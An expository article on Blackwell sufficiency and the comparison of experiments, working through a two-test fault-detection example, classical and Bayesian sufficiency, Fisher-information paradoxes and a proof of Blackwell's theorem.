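# Blackwell sufficiency and what an agent must retain to lose no decision value

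## Decision problems, representations and the value of information

Blackwell sufficiency is a concept from mathematical statistics that describes what an agent can discard from its data without doing worse in later decisions. It is named after David Blackwell, the American mathematician who published the central results in 1951 and 1953. Few agents act on everything they have observed. A doctor works from a page of notes about a patient, and a program uses whatever is still in its memory. Some summaries allow decisions as good as the full data would, but others do so for one decision and lead to much worse results in the next, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this second kind.

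The theory grew out of the related problem of choosing between two experiments. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman under which one experiment is more informative than another if every result attainable with the second is also attainable with the first, whatever the decision. Blackwell linked this definition to sufficiency for two possible states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. A summary of some data is itself an experiment, usually a less informative one, so the same theory applies to what an agent retains.

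### Two tests of one part

A decision problem starts from a state S, the unknown fact on which the outcome depends. Let S be 1 if a machine part is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The prior is the probability distribution over the state before any data arrive, here one half for each value. An experiment is a rule that gives the distribution of the data X for each state. In this example it is two tests, each correct with probability 0.8 and independent given the state. A faulty part therefore gives a positive result on each test with probability 0.8, and a sound part with probability 0.2.

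Bayes' rule turns the data into a posterior, the probability distribution of the state given what the agent has observed.

| Positive results | Chance if faulty | Chance if sound | Overall chance | Posterior of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.941 |
| One | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5 |
| None | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.68 = 0.059 |

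Odds give the same numbers more quickly. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) explains that independent pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale, so they multiply on the odds scale. A positive result multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a negative result divides them by 4. Two positives raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 0.941. A split result leaves the odds even. As in any experiment, the posteriors average to the prior: 0.34 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.059 = 0.5.

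A representation, or statistic, is what the agent keeps of the data, T = T(X), and then acts on. Suppose the agent has room for only one of these:

- The number of positives, which can be 0, 1 or 2 and leads to the posteriors in the table.
- The bit "at least one positive". A faulty part sets it with probability 0.96 and a sound part with probability 0.36, so the posterior is 0.96/1.32 = 0.727 when the bit is on (overall chance 0.66) and 0.059 when it is off (0.34).
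- The first test alone, with the second forgotten. The posterior is 0.8 after a positive and 0.2 after a negative, each with overall chance 0.5.

### Guessing

A decision problem consists of the actions available to the agent and a loss for each pair of state and action. In the simplest one, the agent guesses the state, and its loss is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

A decision rule assigns an action to each value of the representation. It may also randomise, though for an agent with a prior this never lowers the average loss. The expected loss of a rule d is its loss averaged over the states and the data, and the value of a representation is the best expected result that any rule acting on it can attain. With losses the best result is the smallest, so a lower number means a higher value:

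min over d of E[loss(S, d(T))] = Σ over t of P(T = t) × min over a of E[loss(S, a) | T = t]

The right-hand side is more useful for calculation because the agent can treat each value t separately, picking the action a with the smallest expected loss under the posterior given t.

For guessing, that means naming the likelier state. The chance of error is then the smaller of the two posterior probabilities:

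- Number of positives: 0.34 × 0.059 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.059 = 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.20.
- At least one positive: 0.66 × 0.273 + 0.34 × 0.059 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20.
- First test alone: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20.

All three representations attain the same result. With no data the agent would err half the time, so each representation improves the result by 0.30. Some authors, including Liang (2022) in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, reserve the word "value" for this improvement. Here "value" means the attained result, as in Tamuz's notes, and "the value of information" means the improvement over acting without data.

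A second test, as accurate as the first, adds no decision value because it never makes a different guess strictly better, even though it moves the agent's beliefs a long way. If the two tests agree, the posterior rises from 0.8 to 0.941 and the agent keeps its guess. If they disagree, the posterior returns to 0.5 and both guesses are equally good. The answer does not depend on the accuracy, and Liang sets the same puzzle as an exercise with tests that are correct three times in four.

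### Garbling

Some comparisons hold for every decision, and they rest on garbling. Garbling data means passing them through random noise that does not depend on the state. For example, an agent that kept only the number of positives from the two tests could report "positive" for two, "negative" for none, and toss a fair coin to choose between them for one. A faulty part would then yield "positive" with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and a sound part with probability 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, the same probabilities as in the first test. The agent can therefore generate a result as informative as the first test's, even though it no longer knows which test gave which result.

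The bit "at least one positive" is also a garbling of the number of positives, without any randomization. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that no agent has reason to prefer a garbling, because an agent with the original can add the noise itself and then follow whatever rule it would have used on the garbled version. A garbling can only pull the posteriors toward the prior, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* illustrates numerically. The 0.8 after a positive first test is an average of 0.941 and 0.5, with weights 0.34 and 0.16.

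The full data and the number of positives can each be garbled into the other. The number doesn't show which test was positive, but if there was only one positive, an agent can toss a coin to decide which test to credit. Both orders are equally likely whether the part is faulty or sound, so the invented record has the same distribution as the true one in each state. An agent that keeps only the number therefore loses nothing in any decision. No such procedure turns the bit back into the number, or the first test's result into the results of both tests.

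### Abstaining, and costly false alarms

Now suppose the agent can decline to answer, for a loss of 0.1. For any abstention loss c below one half, the best rule is to abstain when the highest posterior probability is at most 1 − c, and otherwise name the most likely state. Here the threshold is 0.9. The rule goes back to Chow in 1970, and Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*.

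- Number of positives: 0.941 clears the threshold and 0.5 does not, so the agent answers after two positives or none and abstains after one. The expected loss is 0.02 + 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.072.
- At least one positive: when the bit is on, the posterior is 0.727 and the agent abstains. When it is off, the probability that the part is sound is 0.941 and the agent says so. The expected loss is 0.66 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.086.
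- First test alone: the highest posterior is 0.8 either way, so the agent always abstains and loses 0.100.

The first test is now worthless, because an agent with no data would also abstain every time and lose 0.100. The second test, which added nothing to the first for guessing, now accounts for the whole improvement from 0.100 to 0.072.

The bit matches the first test for guessing and beats it for abstaining, but it does worse than the first test under a different loss. If the agent must answer, with a loss of 1 for a missed fault, as before, and 3 for a false alarm (calling a sound part faulty), declaring a fault reduces expected loss only when the probability of a fault exceeds 3/4. A positive first test raises that probability to 0.8, so the agent declares a fault after a positive result, and its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.40. The bit raises the probability to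 at most 0.727, so the agent calls every part sound, as it would with no data, and its expected loss is 0.50. If the agent keeps the number of positives, it declares a fault only after two, and its expected loss is 0.34 × 0.059 × 3 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.059 = 0.06 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.24.

Blackwell listed a rule's expected loss in each state instead of one average, which makes the reversal easier to see. For plain guessing, the obvious rule on the bit errs on 36% of sound parts and 4% of faulty ones, while the first test errs on 20% of each. Both average 20%. An agent that sees the number of positives can achieve either pattern, and also the opposite one, 4% of sound parts and 36% of faulty ones, which is preferable when false alarms are especially harmful. Blackwell also showed that, for two states and yes-or-no data, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when, from an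 even prior, its lower posterior is at least as low and its higher posterior at least as high. The bit's posteriors are 0.059 and 0.727, and the first test's are 0.2 and 0.8. The bit has the lower minimum and the first test has the higher maximum, so neither ranks above the other.

| What the agent keeps | Guessing | Abstaining allowed | Costly false alarms | Shannon information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
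| Number of positives | 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| At least one positive | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| First test alone | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column holds the mutual information between the state and the representation, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the state, measured by Shannon entropy. It cannot replace the other columns, because the bit has higher mutual information than the first test but does worse when false alarms are heavily penalized. Rauh and colleagues construct a sharper example with three states, in which the signal with higher mutual information yields an expected reward of 3/8 and the other yields 1/2. Van Rooyen (2025) explains in *On Experiments* that mutual information is itself the value of information for one particular problem, in which the agent reports a probability for each state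 and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true state. A ranking by mutual information therefore need not hold for other decision problems.

The claim that a representation "loses no value" is meaningless unless it specifies which decisions it covers. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, illustrates this with two inputs whose probabilities of belonging to a class are 0.55 and 0.95. A system that only has to name the class can treat them as identical, but one that has to report the probability must distinguish them. Work on learned systems often considers only a limited set of decisions. For example, *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) evaluates representations against a fixed library of possible continuations and does not compare them across all decision problems.

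### The theorem, and what it leaves open about agents

Blackwell's theorem covers the case in which the future decisions are unknown. It implies that a representation attains the value of the full data in every decision problem if and only if it is sufficient, meaning that once the agent knows the representation, the rest of the data is uninformative about the state. Rauh and colleagues note that it is enough to vary the loss while keeping the prior fixed, provided the prior gives every state positive probability. In the example, the number of positives is sufficient and the other two representations are not.

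The example suggests caution in using the theorem in reverse, to infer what an agent represents from how well it performs. An observer who sees an agent guess with an error rate of 0.20 cannot tell which of the three representations it keeps. An average loss of 0.072 with abstention allowed is much more informative, because an agent that merged any two of the three counts would do worse. Yet an agent could achieve that loss with only three labels, "faulty", "sound" and "abstain", and store nothing resembling the number 0.941. It remains open how many tasks, and of what kind, would require an agent to retain more than these labels.

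The theorem also assumes that the agent can compute the best action from whatever it keeps, however much time or computing power that takes. A sufficient representation might still be of little use to an agent short of either.

The value of a representation also depends on when the agent has to decide. Suppose the agent compresses its two results, and a third test of the same accuracy arrives before it has to guess. If it kept the number of positives, it can side with the majority of the three results, and it errs with probability 0.104. If it kept the bit, it errs with probability 0.152, and if it kept only the first result, with probability 0.20. Before the third test, all three representations were equally good for guessing.

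## Classical, Bayesian and predictive sufficiency

In the two-test example, the order of the results adds no information once the number of positives is known. The British statistician Ronald Fisher noticed a property of this kind in 1920 and named it sufficiency in 1922, according to Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Sufficient Statistics*. In Fisher's wording, which the MIT lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) reproduce, a statistic is sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter. Later definitions make "adds information" precise in different ways. Under all of them the number of positives is sufficient in the two-test example, and they differ only in rather unusual models.

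### The classical definition

Classical sufficiency starts from a family of distributions for the data X, one for each value of a parameter θ. There is no prior. A statistic T is sufficient for the family if the distribution of the data given T is the same for every θ:

P(X = x | T = t, θ) does not depend on θ

In n independent tests, each positive with probability θ, any particular sequence with t positives has probability θ^t (1 − θ)^(n − t). There are C(n, t) such sequences, so the probability of t positives in any order is C(n, t) times as large. Given t positives, each sequence therefore has probability 1/C(n, t), as Henrik Hult shows in his lecture notes at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. With three positives in ten tests, each of the 120 possible orders has probability 1/120, whatever θ is.

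A bit that records only whether at least one test was positive fails this check. Given at least one positive, the probability that both tests were positive is 0.64/0.96 = 0.67 for a faulty part and 0.04/0.36 = 0.11 for a sound one, so knowing whether one or both were positive would give further evidence about whether the part is faulty.

The factorisation criterion makes it unnecessary to compute conditional distributions. It states that T is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors, one of which involves the data only through T and the other of which does not involve θ:

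f(x | θ) = g(θ, T(x)) × h(x)

For discrete data the proof is short. If T is sufficient, the probability of x is g(θ, T(x)), the probability of T(x), times h(x), the probability of x given T(x), which does not depend on θ. Conversely, if the likelihood factorises, the probability that T = t is g(θ, t) times the sum of h over all outcomes with T = t. The conditional probability of x given T = t is then h(x) divided by that sum, which does not depend on θ, so T is sufficient.

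For the repeated tests, g is θ^t (1 − θ)^(n − t) and h is 1. The criterion also shows when the count is not sufficient. Suppose the second of the two tests is correct with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The probability that only the first test is positive is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the part is faulty and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is sound. The probability that only the second is positive is 0.18 if the part is faulty and 0.08 if it is sound. The count is 1 in both cases, so no function g of the count can produce both ratios, and the agent has to remember which test was positive.

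### The smallest sufficient statistic

The full data are always sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't require an agent to discard anything. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, which makes it the coarsest sufficient summary.

In a finite model, we can find the minimal sufficient statistic by ignoring outcomes that never occur and grouping the rest by whether their likelihoods are proportional. Two outcomes x and y belong to the same group when f(y | θ) = k f(x | θ) with the same constant k for every θ. For the two equally accurate tests, the likelihoods under "faulty" and "sound" are (0.64, 0.04) for two positives, (0.16, 0.16) for either mixed result and (0.04, 0.64) for two negatives. The three resulting groups correspond to the number of positives.

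The recipe works because of the factorisation criterion. If U is any sufficient statistic, two outcomes with the same value of U have likelihoods that differ only in the factor h. Their likelihoods are proportional, so the outcomes fall in the same group, which means the value of U determines the group. The grouping is also sufficient, because the relative probabilities of the outcomes inside a group are the same for every θ.

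A minimal sufficient statistic merges outcomes whose likelihoods are proportional, even if they are not equal, and this is easy to get wrong. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) considers four outcomes with probabilities θ/3, 2θ/3, (1 − θ)/3 and 2(1 − θ)/3. The first two are proportional, and so are the last two, so one bit recording which pair the outcome belongs to is sufficient. A published criterion that looks for equality would keep all four outcomes distinct, because no two of these expressions are equal.

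The proportionality test, as textbooks usually state it, can fail with continuous data because changing a probability density at a single point does not change the distribution. Cavalcante and Patriota take normal data with unknown mean θ and variance 1, for which the sum of the observations is sufficient. For each θ they set the density to zero at one point of the sample space, choosing the points so that every possible sample has zero density under some θ. No two samples then have proportional likelihoods, so the test wrongly implies that the whole sample is minimal sufficient. Their corrected test applies to a statistic already known to be sufficient and compares likelihoods over only a countable set of parameter values.

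How far an agent can compress its observations also depends on how broad the family is. If the observations are 3, −1 and 2 and the family is the normal one above, the agent can keep just their sum, 4. If the family consists of all densities symmetric about zero, the minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted list of absolute values, here 1, 2 and 3, so the agent can discard only the signs and the order.

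### Posteriors, for every prior or for one

Under the Bayesian definition, usually credited to Andrey Kolmogorov, T is sufficient if, for every prior, the posterior given T equals the posterior given all the data. Suppose one part in ten is faulty. Two positives multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 16, so the probability that the part is faulty becomes 16/25 = 0.64. The agent gets the same answer from the count as from the full record, and the two would also agree under any other prior.

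An agent with a settled prior may only need a statistic that is sufficient under that prior. *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) uses a definition from Godambe (1968), which requires the posterior given the statistic to match the posterior given the full data only for a chosen class of priors. It proves that if the class contains a single prior, the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic. An agent that keeps only its posterior therefore retains as little as it can without losing information about the state.

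With one prior, the state S and the data X have a single joint distribution, and sufficiency becomes a statement about that distribution: X and S are independent given T. An equivalent condition uses mutual information, written I:

I(S; T) = I(S; X)

The equivalence follows from the chain rule. Because T is computed from X, I(S; X) = I(S; T) + I(S; X | T). The last term is the information about the state that remains in the data once T is known, and it is zero exactly when X and S are independent given T. In the example with even priors, this term is 0 bits for the count, 0.13 bits for "at least one positive" and 0.18 bits for the first test alone.

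This version is called predictive sufficiency when S is something the agent will observe later. After two, one or no positives in the first two tests, a third test of the same part comes out positive with probability 0.76, 0.50 or 0.24, regardless of the order of those results. But what the agent needs to remember depends on what it has to predict. If the third test were broken and gave random results, the agent could forget the first two results and forecast just as well.

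### Why the definitions usually agree

For finitely many states, one prior that gives every state positive probability is enough to tie the definitions together. Bayes' rule, solved for the likelihood, reads

P(x | s) = [P(s | x) / P(s)] × P(x)

Suppose the posterior P(s | x) under some full-support prior depends on x only through T(x). Bayes' rule gives P(x | s) = [P(s | x) / P(s)] P(x), where the bracket is a function of s and T(x) and the last factor does not involve s, so T is classically sufficient. Conversely, if the likelihood factorises as g(s, T(x)) h(x), then h(x) cancels in Bayes' rule and the posterior depends on x only through T(x), whatever the prior. It is therefore enough to check sufficiency under one full-support prior to establish it for all priors.

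Much the same argument covers dominated families, in which every member has a density with respect to the same measure. That measure can be a count of outcomes for discrete data, and length, area or volume for normal distributions. The KTH notes prove that the classical and Bayesian definitions are equivalent for all dominated families. Most models in ordinary statistical practice are dominated.

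In a dominated family, a statistic that is sufficient for every pair of distributions is sufficient for the whole family. This can fail in an undominated family. Ramamoorthi (1982), in *Sufficiency and pairwise sufficiency in standard Borel spaces. II*, gives an example on the unit square. For each θ between 0 and 1, the family has a distribution that places a point uniformly at random on the vertical line at θ. It also has a single distribution that places the point at random on the diagonal. The statistic is the point's horizontal coordinate. It is sufficient for any two of these distributions because it almost surely shows which of them produced the point. It is not sufficient for the whole family because, at the coordinate 0.3 for example, the height is uniform if the point came from the vertical line and exactly 0.3 if it came from the diagonal.

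A Bayesian would notice this failure too. Suppose the prior gives the diagonal probability one half and otherwise picks a line at random. Observing the horizontal coordinate leaves the probability of the diagonal at one half, whereas learning the height determines whether the diagonal was chosen. The Bayesian and classical definitions differ only in stranger cases.

### A statistic that is sufficient only for Bayesians

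*A Bayes but Not Classically Sufficient Statistic* (Blackwell and Ramamoorthi, 1982) showed that every classically sufficient statistic is Bayes sufficient in a standard measurable setting, but the converse is false. The counterexample is a testing problem in which Bayesians can reach zero error and classicists cannot. Such a problem can be built from an earlier theorem in *There are no Borel SPLIFs* (Blackwell, 1980).

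The data consist of an infinite random sequence of zeros and ones, X1, X2, ..., together with a bit c. The parameter θ determines c and the distribution of the sequence, and the only restriction is that the probability that Xn differs from c tends to zero as n grows. The statistic keeps the sequence and drops c, and the task is to name c.

Suppose that errors are independent and that Xn is wrong with probability 1/n. The sequence goes wrong infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. But if an agent reads only positions 2, 4, 8, 16, …, the error probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to 1. With probability one, it meets finitely many errors, and the entries it reads converge to c. If the error probability falls more slowly, like 1/log₂ n, those positions have error probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which again have no finite sum, so the agent needs to choose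 sparser positions.

For any prior, the chance that Xn is wrong, averaged over that prior, still tends to zero. A Bayesian can therefore pick positions in the sequence where this average is below 1/2, then below 1/4, and so on, and use the values there to recover c without error. This is an instance of a general fact: a sequence that converges in probability has a subsequence that converges almost surely. Simons (1971) recalls this fact in *Identifying Probability Limits*. Because the Bayesian can choose suitable positions for every prior, dropping c never changes the posterior, and the sequence is Bayes sufficient.

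Classical sufficiency requires one rule that works for every θ. Blackwell's theorem shows that no Borel function gives the limit with probability one for all sequences of this kind. Borel functions are a very wide class that includes any rule one could assemble from countably many elementary steps. If the sequence were classically sufficient, a single function would give the probability that c = 1 given the sequence, for every θ. Since θ fixes c, that function would have to equal c almost surely, which Blackwell's theorem rules out, so the sequence is not classically sufficient.

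The sequence problem violates the assumption of domination. Halmos and Savage proved in 1949 that a dominated family always has countably many members such that any event with probability zero under all of them has probability zero under the whole family. A Bayesian could put positive prior probability on each of those members. The resulting rule would be wrong with probability zero under each of them, and therefore under every θ. In the sequence problem, no countable set of members has this property.

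The importance of this gap is debatable, since it depends on an infinite record and on restricting rules to Borel functions. Kriz and Štěpán (2010) report that limit-finding functions exist if one assumes the continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets. But the gap can also arise with a much smaller family of distributions. *Some orthogonality preserving kernels which are not completely orthogonal* (Mauldin and von Weizsacker, 1991) gives an explicit example with θ between 0 and 1, based on a perturbed coin-tossing model. In this example, a perfect test exists for any prior and any hypothesis about θ, but no estimate is perfect for all θ.

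*Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) also gives a decision-theoretic definition: a statistic is sufficient if every decision procedure based on the data has a counterpart, based on the statistic alone, with the same performance. Roy and Ramamoorthi (1979) studied how this definition relates to the classical and Bayesian ones in *Relationship between bayes, classical and decision theoretic sufficiency*. In the sequence problem, whether the sequence is sufficient in this sense depends on how performance is measured. With the full data, the rule "report c" has zero error at every θ, and no rule based on the sequence matches it at every θ. But under any given prior, the sequence allows the same average loss as the full data. This difference does not arise in finite models, where, by Blackwell's theorem, a statistic is sufficient if and only if using it alone loses no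 value in any decision. In *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, Bahadur (1955) extended a result of this type to many estimation problems.

### A measure of information that misses a loss

Mutual information detects every failure of sufficiency under the agent's prior, but Fisher information does not. Fisher information is the standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. It is the mean square of the score, the derivative of log f(x | θ) with respect to θ. A sufficient statistic preserves Fisher information, and statisticians long believed that any statistic that preserves it must be sufficient. *A sufficiency paradox* (Kagan and Shepp, 2005) gives a counterexample, and *A note on insufficiency and the preservation of Fisher information* (Pollard, 2011) gives a simpler version.

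Let the distance w have density ½w²e^(−w) for w > 0, let a fair coin toss set z to +1 or −1, and let y = θ + zw. The data are y and z, but the statistic keeps only y, so it loses which side of θ y fell on. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 6 and y = 3, both possible values of θ are at distance 3 from y, so y alone leaves the odds even. If z is +1, y lies above θ, so θ must be 0.

Yet the Fisher information is 1 with or without z. The score is 1 − 2/(y − θ) when y is above θ and 2/(θ − y) − 1 when y is below. For a given θ, y determines which formula applies, so observing z doesn't change the score. With w = |y − θ|, the Fisher information is the score's mean square, the integral of ½(2 − w)²e^(−w) over w > 0, which equals 1.

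Fisher information compares θ only with values immediately next to it. The statistic z separates θ from θ + t with certainty only when y lands between them. The density vanishes at distance zero, so the probability of this shrinks like t³, too fast to affect Fisher information, which depends on terms of order t². Kagan and Shepp note that the paradox disappears if the density must be positive everywhere.

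The loss can matter greatly for one observation, but it becomes negligible in large samples. Pollard shows that n values of y alone give an estimate of θ with an error of order n^(−1/2), while the values nearest to θ lie at distances of order n^(−1/3). For a million observations, these orders are 0.001 and 0.01. The estimate then almost always falls between the nearest values on either side of θ, so the agent can use it to reconstruct every missing z. Other numerical measures are more reliable. Mussmann (1988), in *Sufficiency and Jensen's Inequality for Conditional Expectations*, showed that certain convex functions do characterise sufficiency for finite families.

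### What each definition takes for granted

The classical definition assumes a family of models, and enlarging the family can destroy sufficiency. Suppose some parts have a fault that appears only when they are cold. The first test of such a part is positive with probability 0.8, but it warms the part, so the second is positive with probability 0.2. A positive followed by a negative then has probability 0.64 and the reverse order 0.04, while for the two original kinds of part each order has probability 0.16, so the number of positives is no longer sufficient. If the three states are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a cold fault is 0.67 after a positive and then a negative, and 0.11 after the reverse. An agent that remembers only "one positive" assigns it probability 0.52 in both cases.

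Bayesian sufficiency also fails here, because it requires agreement under all priors on the three states, including this one. The version with one joint distribution requires agreement only under the agent's own prior. With a continuous parameter, it therefore allows exceptions on any set of values with prior probability zero. With three states, if the agent's prior rules out cold faults, the count is still sufficient in this sense, and its mutual information with the state equals that of the full record. If the agent later suspects a cold fault, it will need the order of the results, which it has already discarded.

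## Blackwell's theorem and its proof

A garbling of an experiment is never more valuable than the original. Blackwell's theorem is the converse: if one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem, then the second is a garbling of the first. Van Rooyen calls this the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem, since Sherman and Stein were the first to prove it for all finite experiments.

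For finite experiments the theorem concerns tables of probabilities. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes an experiment as a table P with a row for each state and a column for each outcome, so that P(s, x) is the probability of outcome x in state s. Let Q be another experiment on the same states. A garbling is a table M whose entry M(x, y) is the probability of reporting y after observing x. Each row of M sums to 1, and the state appears nowhere in M, since the agent doesn't know it. In this notation the theorem is:

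P is at least as valuable as Q in every decision problem if and only if Q = PM for some garbling M

The left-hand condition covers infinitely many losses and priors, while the right-hand one is a single system of linear equations and inequalities. Rauh and colleagues point out that a linear programme, a standard computation that takes fairly little compute, can determine whether a suitable M exists.

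### From garbling to value

Suppose Q = PM, and take any decision rule d for Q. An agent that has P instead observes x, draws y at random from row x of M, and takes the action d(y). In state s, it draws y with probability

Σ over x of P(s, x) × M(x, y) = Q(s, y)

This is the probability that Q would have produced y. In each state, the two agents therefore take any given action with the same probability and have the same expected loss, whatever the loss function and the prior. The agent with P may also have better rules available, so its best result is at least as good as the other agent's.

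### From value to garbling

The converse is harder because an agent with P might match Q by a different method in each problem. The theorem guarantees a single M that works for every problem.

A short proof uses a separating hyperplane. Liang presents a version due to de Oliveira, and de Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, gives one that constructs the loss explicitly. Consider every table PM that an agent could produce by garbling P. These tables form a convex set, because an agent can toss a coin to choose between two garblings and the result is again a garbling. The set is also closed and bounded. If Q lies outside it, a hyperplane separates the two, which means that there are numbers h(s, y) such that, for every garbling M,

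Σ h(s, y) × Q(s, y) > Σ h(s, y) × (PM)(s, y)

where both sums run over all states s and outcomes y. These numbers define a decision problem. Let the available actions be the outcomes of Q, choose any prior π that gives every state positive probability, and set

loss(s, y) = C − h(s, y) / π(s)

with the constant C large enough to keep every loss non-negative. An agent with Q can name the outcome it observed, and its expected loss is C minus the left-hand sum. An agent with P must choose which outcome to name by some rule M, and its expected loss is C minus the right-hand sum, which is larger for every M. So if Q is not a garbling of P, there is a problem in which Q does strictly better.

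The two-test example can be drawn in the plane. Let P be the first test alone and let Q be the bit "at least one positive". Suppose an agent generates a yes-or-no report from the first test, reporting "yes" with probability a after a positive and b after a negative. The probability of "yes" is then u = 0.8a + 0.2b for a faulty part and v = 0.2a + 0.8b for a sound one. As a and b range from 0 to 1, the points (u, v) fill a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 1).

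The bit corresponds to the point (0.96, 0.36), which lies outside. The expression 4u − v is at most 3 anywhere in the parallelogram, but for the bit it is 3.84 − 0.36 = 3.48. The line 4u − v = 3 therefore separates them, and its coefficients are the costs to use: 4 for a missed fault and 1 for a false alarm. With even priors the expected loss is

½ × [4(1 − u) + v] = 2 − ½(4u − v)

which is 0.26 for the bit and at least 0.50 for anything based on the first test. The distinction missing from the first test is whether a part that passed it went on to fail the second. A loss that heavily penalises missed faults makes that distinction valuable.

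Exchanging the roles of the first test and the bit gives another line. For any report generated from the bit, u − 3v is at most 0, while the first test attains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. These coefficients correspond to a loss of 1 for a missed fault and 3 for a false alarm. This is the earlier problem in which the first test had an expected loss of 0.40 and the bit 0.50.

Börgers proves the converse with a game, which shows more directly how one garbling can work for every loss. A critic chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each pair of state and outcome, and an imitator chooses a garbling M. The critic's payoff is the expected loss under PM minus the expected loss under Q, with all states equally likely. If P is at least as valuable as Q in every problem, the imitator can answer any choice of losses with a garbling that keeps the payoff at or below zero. The game has an equilibrium, so a single garbling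 M₀ does this against every choice of losses. If PM₀ gave some outcome a higher probability than Q does in some state, the critic could get a positive payoff by putting a loss of 1 on that pair and 0 on all others. So no entry of PM₀ exceeds the corresponding entry of Q, and since the rows of both tables sum to 1, the tables are equal.

### Representations

Now let the two experiments be the full data X and a representation T = T(X). The data are at least as valuable as T, since the agent can compute T from them. The open question is when T is as valuable as the data. De Heide proves that, for finitely many states and observations, three conditions are equivalent:

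- T attains the same Bayes risk as X, meaning the same best expected loss under a given prior, in every finite decision problem.
- Some random procedure that does not depend on the state turns T into a record with the same distribution as X in every state.
- T is sufficient.

The equivalence of the first two conditions is Blackwell's theorem. Proving sufficiency from them takes another step, because an invented record with the right distribution is not the true record. This step compares the mutual information that T and X each have with the state. T is computed from X, so it carries no more information about the state than X does. The invented record is computed from T and noise and carries as much information as X, so T must carry at least as much as X. The two amounts are therefore equal, which for a function of the data is equivalent to sufficiency. De Heide's proof makes the same comparison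 with relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Its average over the prior here equals the mutual information.

A single full-support prior π is enough for the first condition, because rescaling the loss has the same effect as changing the prior. A problem with prior ρ has the same expected losses as a problem with prior π in which each loss in state s is multiplied by ρ(s)/π(s). Suppose one part in ten is faulty and every wrong guess has a loss of 1. With even priors, the equivalent problem has a loss of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a missed fault and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a false alarm.

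The equivalence limits how far an agent can compress its data. De Heide shows that if no two possible observations have proportional likelihoods, a representation that preserves the Bayes risk in every problem must give each observation its own value, so it can only relabel the observations.

This condition is easy to meet. For example, an agent might run ten independent tests on one part, with accuracies 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and so on up to 29/30. A positive result multiplies the odds of a fault by 2 on the first test, 3 on the second, and so on through the first ten primes to 29. A negative result divides the odds by the same number. Because factorisation into primes is unique, each of the 1,024 possible records leads to different odds. The agent could store only the posterior, but the posterior can take 1,024 values, so the agent's memory still needs 1,024 states. If the ten tests were equally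 accurate, the agent could store the count of positives, which needs only 11 states.

De Heide notes that this conclusion depends on demanding exact preservation in every finite problem. Coarser representations may be possible if the agent faces a narrower set of losses or tolerates a small shortfall, which Le Cam's deficiency measures.

An agent may also need more data when it doesn't know the later question. De Heide considers an agent that measures m unknown signs, each with independent normal noise, and learns which sign it will be asked about only after it stops measuring. To keep the error rate for each sign below a fixed limit, the agent needs on average exactly m times as many measurements as it would for one sign. The factor is m because a measurement of one sign carries no information about the others, so it doesn't hold for unknown questions in general.

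### A partial order, and not an order by bits

When neither of two experiments is a garbling of the other, each is strictly better in some decision problem. The Blackwell order is therefore partial, and assigning each experiment a single number cannot reproduce it.

Suppose the state is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and either of two noisy channels can transmit it. The first erases the bit with probability 0.4 and otherwise delivers it correctly. The second always delivers a bit but flips it with probability 0.1.

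| | Erases with probability 0.4 | Flips with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Expected loss, guessing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss, abstaining allowed at 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

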